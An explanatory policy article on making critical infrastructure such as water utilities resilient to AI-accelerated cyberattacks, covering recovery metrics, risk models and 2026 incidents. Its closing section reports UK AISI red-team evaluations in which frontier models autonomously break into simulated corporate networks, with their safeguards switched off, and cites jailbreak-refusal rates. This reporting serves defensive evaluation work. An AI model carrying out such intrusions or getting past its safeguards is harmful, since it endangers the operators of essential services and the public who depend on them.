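# Operational resilience as a policy target against AI-accelerated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

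## What operational resilience means and how it differs from prevention

Operational resilience is the ability to keep an essential service above a set minimum during a disruption and to restore it within a set time. Hospitals with standby generators and towns with full water towers have long practiced it. Governments have recently made it a policy target, alongside the older one of keeping attackers out, for defending critical infrastructure (the systems a society needs to function, such as electricity, water, health care, transport, communications and finance). They did so because foreign intruders gained lasting, hidden access to American networks and because AI models can find and exploit software flaws faster than governments can fix them.

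### Critical infrastructure and the computers that run it

The United States counts sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, from dams and chemicals to financial services, and private companies own and run much of that infrastructure. The sectors depend on one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which a grid operator loses a radio link it uses to monitor its lines. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance on the grid spreads into a blackout that can affect water treatment, sewage collection and pipelines.

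All these sectors use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, bills and patient records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. A common OT device is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that compares a sensor reading with a target and opens a valve or starts a motor. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026), Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, says that a breach of a billing system costs money, while a breach of a treatment plant can make people sick or put untreated sewage in a river.

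OT is also much harder to patch, meaning to update with the maker's fix for a known flaw. An office laptop can be patched overnight, but NIST explains that a patch for a pump controller must first be tested thoroughly by both the vendor and the plant, and that staff must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead because many processes run continuously. Often only one vendor can service the equipment, and that vendor may withdraw support if the plant installs another company's security software. OT typically stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, so some of it runs on operating systems that no longer receive patches. Age mattered less when this equipment wasn't connected to other systems, but operators have since connected it to their offices and to remote maintenance staff, and attackers can use the same connections.

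AI matters here because it can be used to search for software flaws. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and its developer can restrict who uses it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so nobody can withdraw access afterwards. The capability lag is the time between a capability appearing in a restricted frontier model and appearing in a model that adversaries can use freely. For a plant that needs weeks to arrange one patch, that lag is time to prepare, and it may be short. Thomas Lind, a former intelligence officer who was policy director at the White House's national cyber office until June 2026, said the rapid spread of these tools beyond certain governments and large firms had drastically cut the time available to respond, according to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat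 cyberattacks as routine*.

A planning assumption is a written statement of what operators think an attacker can do, such as take down the telephone network. Operators can design and test against it even when they cannot know an attacker's exact capabilities. Some of the evidence for planning assumptions comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where researchers test attacks or defenses.

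Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later, for example in a conflict. Measures that keep attackers out do little about those already inside. US officials have warned for years about a Chinese-linked group they call Volt Typhoon, which has infiltrated American infrastructure and which they fear could use its access during an invasion of Taiwan. Utility Dive reports that this campaign, more than any other, persuaded government and industry strategists to make keeping systems running during an attack their primary goal.

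### Two questions and the numbers that answer them

Prevention covers the measures that lower the chance that an attacker gets in or reaches a vital system, such as strong passwords, patches, firewalls, and barriers between the office network and the control network. It can be measured by the probability of a compromise, say 5 percent a year. Operational resilience assumes a compromise has happened and is measured by how much of the service continues and how soon the rest returns. A water utility might promise at least 60 percent of normal supply throughout and full supply within eight hours.

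A utility can be good at prevention and poor at resilience, or the reverse. A plant with excellent firewalls may have no staff left who can run the pumps by hand, while a village waterworks that never changed its default password may have an operator ten minutes away who can. Some measures help with both. A barrier between office and control networks makes the pumps harder to reach and also makes isolation easier (disconnecting vital systems from all other networks while they keep delivering the service). Rebuild (restoring vital systems from trusted offline copies and spare equipment when the existing ones cannot be trusted) shortens the outage but does not change the chance of compromise.

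Engineers who plan for recovery work with two standard targets. *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives*, documentation from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, gives the usual definitions. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the maximum acceptable delay between the interruption of a service and its restoration. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered, so it limits how much recent data an organization can lose. If a hospital copies its records at midnight and the system fails at 6 p.m., it loses eighteen hours of entries. An RPO of four hours would have required a copy at least every four hours.

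Pre-positioning makes a recovery point objective (RPO) harder to meet. If an intruder altered a controller's program in March, every backup made since then may contain the change, so the latest trustworthy backup can be much older than the latest backup. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) advises water utilities to check a backup for malicious logic before loading it.

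Impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption to a service that an operator or regulator decides in advance is bearable. Financial regulators have built rules around it. NIST's *MTD* glossary entry defines a similar term, maximum tolerable downtime, as the time a process can be down without significant harm to the organization's mission. A recovery time objective (RTO) is usually set for a system, while an impact tolerance is set for the service people receive, so the two can differ. If a utility will tolerate twelve hours without running water, its control system could have an RTO of three days and the utility would still stay within its tolerance, provided that staff could pump by hand in the meantime. Without that fallback, the control system has to be restored within twelve hours of the water tower running dry.

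### The four goals in NIST's engineering guidance

*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), which specialists usually cite as NIST SP 800-160 volume 2, turns these ideas into an engineering framework. The framework assumes that the adversary will breach the defenses and establish a long-term presence. Its term "cyber resiliency" describes systems that depend on computers rather than services as customers experience them, but the goals apply to services too.

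The first goal is to anticipate attacks, which means staying prepared with contingency plans and intelligence about threats. The second is to withstand them, which means continuing essential functions despite an attack. This requires deciding beforehand which functions are essential and what each depends on. Ross and colleagues point out that withstanding an attack does not require detecting it. For example, staff can keep a pump running with a hand switch even if they mistake the attack for an equipment fault.

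Recovering means restoring functions during and after the attack, which can be done piece by piece. A key difficulty is judging how far to trust each restored piece, since an attacker may exploit the confusion to gain a new foothold. Recovery may also be partial; Ross and colleagues compare a resilient system to a human body, which cannot always return to its earlier health after an injury but can adapt. The fourth goal is to adapt by changing functions, or the systems that support them, as technology, operations or threats change. Their 2021 examples of such changes already included AI.

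Preventing or avoiding an attack is still one of the eight more specific objectives that Ross and colleagues list under their four goals, though they consider it feasible only "under restricted circumstances." Twelve of their fourteen techniques, all except deception and unpredictability, also apply to fires, floods and equipment failures. A town council whose last emergency was a storm may therefore be more willing to fund them.

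Redundancy protects less well against attacks than against accidents. NIST warns that it may not be enough protection against an attack. Two identical controllers will rarely fail on the same night by chance, but an attacker who can disable one can probably disable the other.

### One water utility, the same intrusion twice

At an imaginary town utility, one controller runs the pump that fills the water tower. The tower holds eight hours of supply at normal use, and the utility has set its impact tolerance at twelve hours without running water. One night an attacker gets past the firewall, locks the staff out of the controller and stops the pump. In one version of this scenario, the utility has only preventive controls, which have just failed. In the other, it also has a pump that staff can run by hand, a spare controller and an offline copy of the controller's program.

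| Hours since the pump stopped | Preventive controls only | Manual fallback and offline backups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Staff cannot log in and have no other way to run the pump. They ask residents to halve their use. | A crew starts the pump by hand. |
| 14 | The tower is empty and the taps run dry. | Supply is normal. Staff take shifts at the pump. |
| 30 | The contractor who holds the only copy of the program is still busy in other towns. | Staff load the checked copy onto the spare controller. |
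| 48 | The contractor restores the controller and water returns. | Automatic control has been back since the day before. |
| Time without running water | 34 hours | None |

The probability of compromise and the compromise itself were the same in both runs, so a yearly count of breaches would show one for each utility. But the first utility exceeded its impact tolerance by 22 hours, while the second stayed well within its tolerance.

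After a wave of attacks on American water systems in late July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged utilities to keep their own secure copy of controller programs, so that the company that installed the equipment would not hold the only one. *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing body, relays that advice and an FBI observation that several victims had similar network setups supplied by third parties. Customers of one supplier may therefore all need help in the same week, and the supplier may be unable to help them all promptly.

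Real incidents resemble both columns. In 2023, hackers whom US authorities described as Iranian-backed shut down a device that regulated water pressure at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose water authority serves about 22,000 people. According to *If you told me to list 10 things that would go wrong* (Levy, 2024), an alarm sounded, crews switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing, but not every water authority has a built-in manual backup. The same campaign, aimed at the same make of controller, left about 160 households in County Mayo, Ireland, without water for two days, according to *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers* (The Record). It is unclear whether the Irish scheme had a manual fallback, so the contrast is only suggestive.

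The 2026 wave offers better evidence because it hit many utilities at once. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700, residents drew on a storage tank while workers took manual control of the pump. McLaughlin reports that flow returned in a couple of hours. Other places issued boil-water notices. The FBI and EPA concluded that the extent of the damage depended on the controller's function and model, the equipment it served, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

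Manual operation is also only a temporary fallback. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, and two people cannot staff a pump around the clock for weeks. Some processes cannot be run manually at all because they need faster or steadier control than a person can provide.

### The policy shift: the Black Hat panel of August 2026

Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, told a conference in June 2026 that "we are going to see an adversarial disruption of our critical infrastructure." American, Canadian and British officials gave the clearest statement of what that expectation implies in August, about a week after the water attacks, on a panel at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas.

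Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that cyber compromise is "not a black swan anymore," meaning that it is no longer a rare event that nobody could foresee. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), he wanted money spent deliberately on "harm reduction, not just risk reduction," which involves assuming that the attacker is already in and working out how critical services can continue. Risk reduction in this sense is close to prevention, and harm reduction is close to operational resilience.

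Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US federal government, said that federal cyber policy over the past decade mostly followed crises, such as the breaches of the Office of Personnel Management and the software company SolarWinds, and aimed to prevent a repeat of the same failure. He argued that the next decade's policy has to anticipate attacks and keep agencies working under pressure. "Things will go down," he said, and security chiefs should ask their colleagues now what plan B is.

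Rajiv Gupta, who heads the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, said governments will have no "patch army" to fix every organization's vulnerable systems. Canada is therefore working out which basic services it must preserve in an extreme disruption, including a hypothetical loss of internet access for up to three months. Nextgov calls the project "Minimum Viable Canada," while Cybersecurity Dive calls it "Minimum Vital Canada." The American record suggests that setting such priorities is difficult. According to Utility Dive, successive administrations have tried for years to list the country's most important infrastructure assets, with little success. Through its newer CI Fortify program, modeled on an Australian one, CISA asks operators to prepare for downtime and offline work.

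"The immediate challenge is not runaway AI," said Jonathon Ellison, director for national resilience at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The more pressing problem for many organizations is the known weaknesses left in their networks by years of underinvestment, and policy discussions can focus too much on AI discovering new ones. The attackers in the water incidents, for example, did not need a frontier model to find their targets, which were controllers exposed to the open internet, some with factory-set passwords.

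Still, Ellison and Alm are closer than their quotations suggest. Alm worried that AI makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in older technology, which are Ellison's backlog. If both are right, an old flaw that attackers overlooked for a decade because it was tedious to find becomes more dangerous even though nothing in the plant has changed. Clearing the backlog is prevention, and worth doing. But OT patching is so slow that much of the backlog will remain when attackers' tools improve, which is the practical argument for having a fallback.

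### Where resilience does not help

Restoring a service does not undo data theft. An operator can recover stolen customer records from a backup, but the thief still has a copy. An RPO limits how much data the operator loses, but not how much an intruder reads. Ross and colleagues include stealing information among the aims of sophisticated adversaries, and a utility's network diagrams could help with a later attack. The useful measures against theft are those that keep the intruder away from the data, limit what any one account can reach, or make the stolen files unreadable.

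Physical harm is the more serious case. NIST lists injury and death among the possible consequences of an OT incident, along with damaged equipment, contaminated products and released hazardous materials. A utility can replace a wrecked pump if it has a spare or can wait for a new one, but it cannot undo an illness. Even a short outage can leave water unsafe to drink after service returns, because untreated groundwater may seep into the pipes when a water system loses pressure.

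An impact tolerance stated in hours does not apply to harm that is immediate and permanent. If a compromised controller could add too much of a chemical or burst a main, the operator has to stop the dangerous action before it happens. The operator can do this by keeping the attacker away from the controller or by fitting safety equipment that detects the unsafe condition and shuts the process down. This shutdown may cut off the service, and the operator should accept that outage.

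## Models of what prevention and recovery each buy

A utility with a fixed security budget can spend it on making a breach less likely or on making the resulting outage smaller and shorter. A few simple models estimate the benefit of each choice, which depends heavily on how many attempts attackers make. AI makes those attempts cheaper.

### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that each attempt on a utility succeeds with probability p and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is what remains:

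1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1 percent, 100 attempts a year give a 9.5 percent chance of a breach, and 5,000 attempts give a 99.3 percent chance. Halving p at 5,000 attempts still leaves a 91.8 percent chance. To get back to 9.5 percent, the utility would have to cut p by a factor of fifty, the same as the growth in attempts.

AI can raise p as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks an attack into steps that must all succeed and multiplies their probabilities. For illustration, ten steps with a 50 percent chance of success each give a p of about 0.1 percent. If an AI model raised the chance for each step to 60 percent, p would be about six times as high, and the chance of a breach in 100 attempts would rise from about 9 percent to about 45 percent. Because every step must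 succeed, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula treats each attempt as independent of the others, but many real attempts target the same vulnerability. If the utility has fixed it, all of those attempts fail.

If 10 percent of utilities have a vulnerability that lets in one attempt in a hundred and the rest have none, the average p is again 0.1 percent. But 5,000 attempts on a randomly chosen utility now have a 10 percent chance of causing a breach, instead of 99.3 percent, because attackers get into practically every utility that has the vulnerability and none of the others. Permanently fixing a vulnerability is therefore worth much more than the formula suggests.

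The advantage lasts only while no new flaws appear. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves this for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, though the same reasoning fits any list of flaws. The defender eventually closes every flaw if the list is fixed at N flaws, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each remaining flaw, and repairs work and last. The chance that any flaw is left after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. A plant with 100 flaws and a 5 percent weekly chance of finding each one would have at least a 95 percent chance of having closed them all after about three years. If new flaws keep arriving, the defender still closes each one eventually, but may never have all of them closed at once.

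Infrastructure is closer to the second case, since operators keep connecting new equipment and cannot always patch the old. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue waiting for repair, and finds that the queue grows substantially when AI speeds up only the attackers. Attackers can also draw in other attackers, which *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models as a branching process. The simple formula is thus a reasonable guide for a plant where new flaws keep appearing, but far too pessimistic for one that has few flaws and fixes them.

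### How much service an outage costs

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to measure what a community loses in an earthquake. Their measure tracks the quality of a service, Q(t), from 0 to 100 percent, and takes the area between full service and actual service from the start of the disruption, t₀, to full recovery, t₁:

Resilience loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

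If service stays at one level throughout, the loss is the missing percentage multiplied by the number of days. Five days at zero service is a loss of 500 percent-days. If staff can deliver 60 percent of normal service by hand for those five days, the loss is 5 × 40 = 200. If they also have a spare controller and a clean backup, and finish the rebuild in two days, the loss is 2 × 40 = 80.

A fast rebuild with no manual operation would mean two days at zero, which is also a loss of 200 percent-days. It therefore gets the same score as five days at 60 percent, although a hospital would find them very different. *RESMETRIC* (2025) describes this weakness of area measures, but *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) finds that the measures are prevalent in research on energy systems. One remedy is to count the time service spends below a set minimum. If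 the hospital needs half its normal water, the rebuild without manual operation leaves it short for two days, while manual operation never leaves it short. An impact tolerance works the same way, so operators need it alongside the area.

### When a smaller loss is worth more than a lower chance

If every breach causes its own outage, the expected yearly loss is n × p × L, where L is the loss per breach. With 5,000 attempts, a p of 0.1 percent and 500 percent-days per breach, the utility can expect five breaches and a loss of 2,500 percent-days. Halving either p or L cuts the expected loss to 1,250 percent-days, so the utility should buy whichever reduction is cheaper.

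Murray and colleagues use the same structure but split n into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They estimated that AI available in 2025 raised the risk in seven of nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, so a planner cannot assume that AI only multiplies attempts. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, most of which came from language models simulating experts.

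The equality between p and L no longer holds if a second breach adds no further loss. For example, an intruder who wants to stop a plant during a conflict needs to get in only once. The expected loss is then [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × L. The table gives this loss in percent-days, with p at 0.1 percent and L at 500 before any improvement.

| Attempts a year | No improvement | p halved | L halved |
|---|---|---|---|
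| 100 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 5,000 | 497 | 459 | 248 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |

At 100 attempts, halving p and halving L reduce the loss by the same amount. At 5,000 attempts, halving p reduces it by only 8 percent, and at 20,000 by almost nothing, while halving L still reduces it by half. This is the strongest mathematical argument for resilience as a policy target.

This argument counts against small improvements in p, not against prevention in general. A utility that takes an exposed controller off the internet may cut the attempts that reach it from thousands to a handful, which puts it back in the top row or better.

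### How much prevention is worth paying for

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on lowering the chance of a breach. In their model an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and with the lower probability S(z, v) if it spends z. Each dollar buys less protection than the one before. If an attack is certain to come, the firm's net gain is

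[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where L is now in dollars. The firm should stop spending when one more dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss.

A breach that would cost $400,000 and has a 50 percent chance of happening carries an expected loss of $200,000. Under one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for S, with their example value for how well security spending works, the best budget is about $41,000, which lowers the chance of a breach only to 35 percent. The firm rationally accepts the remaining risk because further protection would cost more than it saves.

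For two families of such formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. In one family, the best budget drops to zero once a system is vulnerable enough, around 70 percent in their example, because protecting the system is too expensive. The model holds the loss per breach fixed, so it cannot represent a manual fallback that reduces that loss. But if a plant is too old to protect at a sensible price, money spent on reducing the loss may achieve more than money spent on preventing breaches.

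The 37 percent figure has since become a popular rule of thumb, but it should be treated with caution. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed cases that meet all the model's conditions and justify spending up to 50 percent. When he relaxed one technical condition, he found cases that approach 100 percent. Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou still recommend 37 percent as a general ceiling now that attackers use AI, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026).

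A more basic problem for infrastructure is that the original model explicitly excludes public assets and catastrophic losses, and a firm using it counts only its own losses. When a water utility fails, its customers bear much of the loss. If the breach in the example cost the whole town $4 million, the same formula would justify spending about $347,000, more than eight times what the utility would spend based on its own losses.

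### What happens when both sides search harder

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to look for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled what happens as both put more effort into the search. A system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed, so until one side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

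A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when the defender finds them all. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still misses many flaws, and helps the defender later, when it misses few.

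The model assumes that no new flaws appear and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous, and that defenders would clearly benefit in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats how to steer this balance as an open question, because tools that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

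The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, which is optimistic for operational technology (OT). If plants fix only half of the flaws defenders find, the attacker has about 38 usable flaws when each side finds 50, and 50 when each side finds all 100. The balance therefore never shifts in the defender's favor as both sides find more flaws. Better AI tools could make office software safer while making water plants less safe, unless the plants also learn to patch faster or to operate without the affected computers.

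### Deterrence by denial

Resilience may also reduce the number of attacks through deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its purpose rather than by threatening retaliation. The Strategist's *Resilient critical infrastructure is its own deterrence* (2025), part of a series supported by Microsoft, argues that adversaries now consider both whether they can break a system and whether breaking it will matter.

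Majumdar and Chavan model this idea mathematically. The defender first chooses how quickly to find flaws, m, and how quickly to repair a compromised system, μ. The attacker sees both and decides how much effort to make. The attacker gives up if m × μ reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a working exploit and falls with the cost of searching for one. In their illustrative example, the threshold is 4. With both rates at 1, the chance of compromise is 50 percent. Doubling either rate lowers it to 29 percent, and doubling both deters the attack. Faster repair also shortens any compromise that does happen.

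Cheap AI could undo this deterrence by lowering the cost of searching. If that cost fell by three quarters, the threshold would rise from 4 to 16, and a defender who had just reached the old threshold would again face a 50 percent chance of compromise. A manual fallback lowers the threshold by making an intrusion less valuable, though it doesn't remove the intruder.

Resilience can deter only attackers who want an outage and know about the fallback. A thief who wants customer records gains just as much from a resilient utility, and a criminal who scans the whole internet may never find out which utilities can pump by hand. The Strategist cites Ukraine's wartime move to cloud services and satellite links, which helped reduce the effect of Russian strikes. But Russia kept attacking, so the example is better evidence that resilience limits damage than that it deters attacks. Planners should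 treat deterrence as a possible bonus and leave it out of their estimates of expected loss.

### Shared suppliers

A calculation made for one utility can badly mislead a government that oversees many. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, that a compromised AI model, vendor or update channel can hit otherwise unrelated organizations.

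If 100 utilities each have a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach, an average of five are breached each year, whether or not the breaches are independent. If they are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one year is about one in ten million. If the utilities all depend on one supplier and are always breached together, the chance that all 100 are breached in one year is 5 percent.

Limited recovery capacity makes the difference larger. Suppose one contractor can restore one utility a day. If five utilities fail at once, they lose 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 days of service in total, while 100 lose 5,050. The expected loss is about 253 days a year with the shared supplier and about 17 with independent failures, even if all of a year's independent breaches happen on the same day.

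The loss per breach grows with the number of other victims waiting for the same help. A utility with its own backups and trained staff doesn't have to wait. Prevention at the supplier is also unusually valuable here, since one repair can protect all 100 customers.

### Weaker incentives to prevent

Another worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when an accident would hurt less. In the Gordon-Loeb example, if a good fallback halves the $400,000 loss, the best prevention budget drops from $41,000 to nothing, and the chance of a breach rises from 35 to 50 percent. The utility's expected loss plus prevention spending still falls from about $183,000 to $100,000, before the cost of the fallback.

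Majumdar and Chavan's model gives a milder result, because their attacker responds to the defender's choices and makes less effort when a successful attack won't last long. In one of their examples, a defender who can also invest in repair needs less than half as much discovery capability as one who cannot. The chance of compromise is 58 percent for both, but the defender who can invest in repair spends less than half as much time compromised on average.

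Both are calculations of the best budget, not observations of what utilities do. They suggest that people who depend on the service can be better off even if prevention weakens. The exceptions are harms that a fallback does not reduce, such as stolen data or contaminated water. More frequent intrusions increase the danger of those harms, so regulators have good reason to keep minimum preventive rules however well an operator can recover.

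### Averages and catastrophes

Very different outages can also have the same expected loss. A town that loses its water for five days every year has an expected loss of 500 percent-days a year, and so does a group of 100 towns that all lose their water for the same five days once a century. Neighbors can send tanker trucks to the one town, but when all 100 lose their water, the neighbors need the trucks themselves. Gordon and Loeb left out catastrophic losses because people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, so a model based on expected loss recommends too little protection.

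*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues chiefly that only structural prevention, put in place beforehand, reduces the part of the risk that is both systemic and irreversible, and that the attackers' advantage in that part compounds as attackers and defenders both improve. This is persuasive for immediate harm, such as an explosion or a poisoning.

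Many irreversible harms, however, come from outages that last too long. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can get through a two-day blackout, but patients may die on the fourth day. Percent-days count the fourth day the same as the first, so they understate the value of restoring power before the fuel runs out. To protect that hospital, the grid operator's impact tolerance has to be shorter than three days, regardless of how much damage the average outage does.

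## Controlled tests of what frontier models can do to a network

Researchers cannot attack real utilities to measure p, the chance that a single attempt on a utility succeeds, so they direct AI models at simulated networks and count how often the attacks succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has had to build harder tests as models solved the old ones. Its results indicate which parts of an attack a frontier model can carry out alone, but they do not give a value of p for any particular plant.

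### Narrow tasks timed against human experts

In AISI's narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The lowest tier suits a person with less than a year's experience, and AISI says the highest typically requires ten years or more. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

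Models can also be much faster than people. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

AISI summarizes these results with a measure called the 80 percent time horizon. It defines each task's length as the time a human expert needs, then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This means it was estimated to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, regardless of how long the model itself took.

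In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

The length of the tasks a model can handle grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, an operator that tests its defenses once a year would face models that can handle tasks about six times as long as they could at the previous test.

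Later models exceeded even the faster trend, in which the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. Reaching 12 hours would take about five and a half doublings, or about 26 months on that trend. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and the model succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

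The test then stopped working as a measure because AISI had almost no tasks that the models sometimes failed. It needs such tasks to find where a model's success rate drops to 80 percent. AISI had already made the suite harder by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A separate AISI study found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast they appear to improve.

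The 4.7-month figure is also less exact than it looks, because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Still, the result stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Planners can be fairly confident that the doubling time is months rather than years, but extending the curve is not a reliable way to predict when a model will be able to attack a given plant.

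### The Last Ones

A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step may still fail to complete the whole sequence. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) writes that the institute added cyber ranges to its testing partly because its narrow tasks lacked this complexity and realistic monitoring.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's office network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished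 in 6 of 10 runs.

A 30 percent success rate is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Five independent runs would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, though real attempts may not be independent, since a failed one can alert the defender. Runs are also cheap, at about $85 for a full-length run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

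According to AISI, its ranges also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. A success rate on The Last Ones therefore covers only the later steps in the kind of attack chain whose step probabilities Murray and colleagues multiply together, and an attacker's overall chance of success is lower.

The network was also easy to attack because nobody was defending it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. Many small utilities' office networks fit that description, so the result matters for infrastructure, but it is not evidence about well-defended networks.

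### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on December 1 it published results from the hardest, "Zero Energy."

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors the machines for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that handles research.

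The most important difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route to that goal. The Last Ones contained a planned sequence of weaknesses, so a solution was certain to exist. Zero Energy may have had no solution, and a model could succeed only by finding a way in that the designers did not know about.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well on The Last Ones, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.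 Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Some conditions favored the models. The designers had intended them to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Unlike most organizations' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services. But real networks also have misconfigured routers and missing updates, and a typical water utility's network has far more of both than one that specialists spent five months securing. The more serious limitation of the test is that no person or AI system was responding to the attack.

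AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, the training and filters that block dangerous requests (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range results therefore measure what the models can do for someone who has defeated their safeguards or has a comparable model without any, rather than what an ordinary customer can do with them today. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

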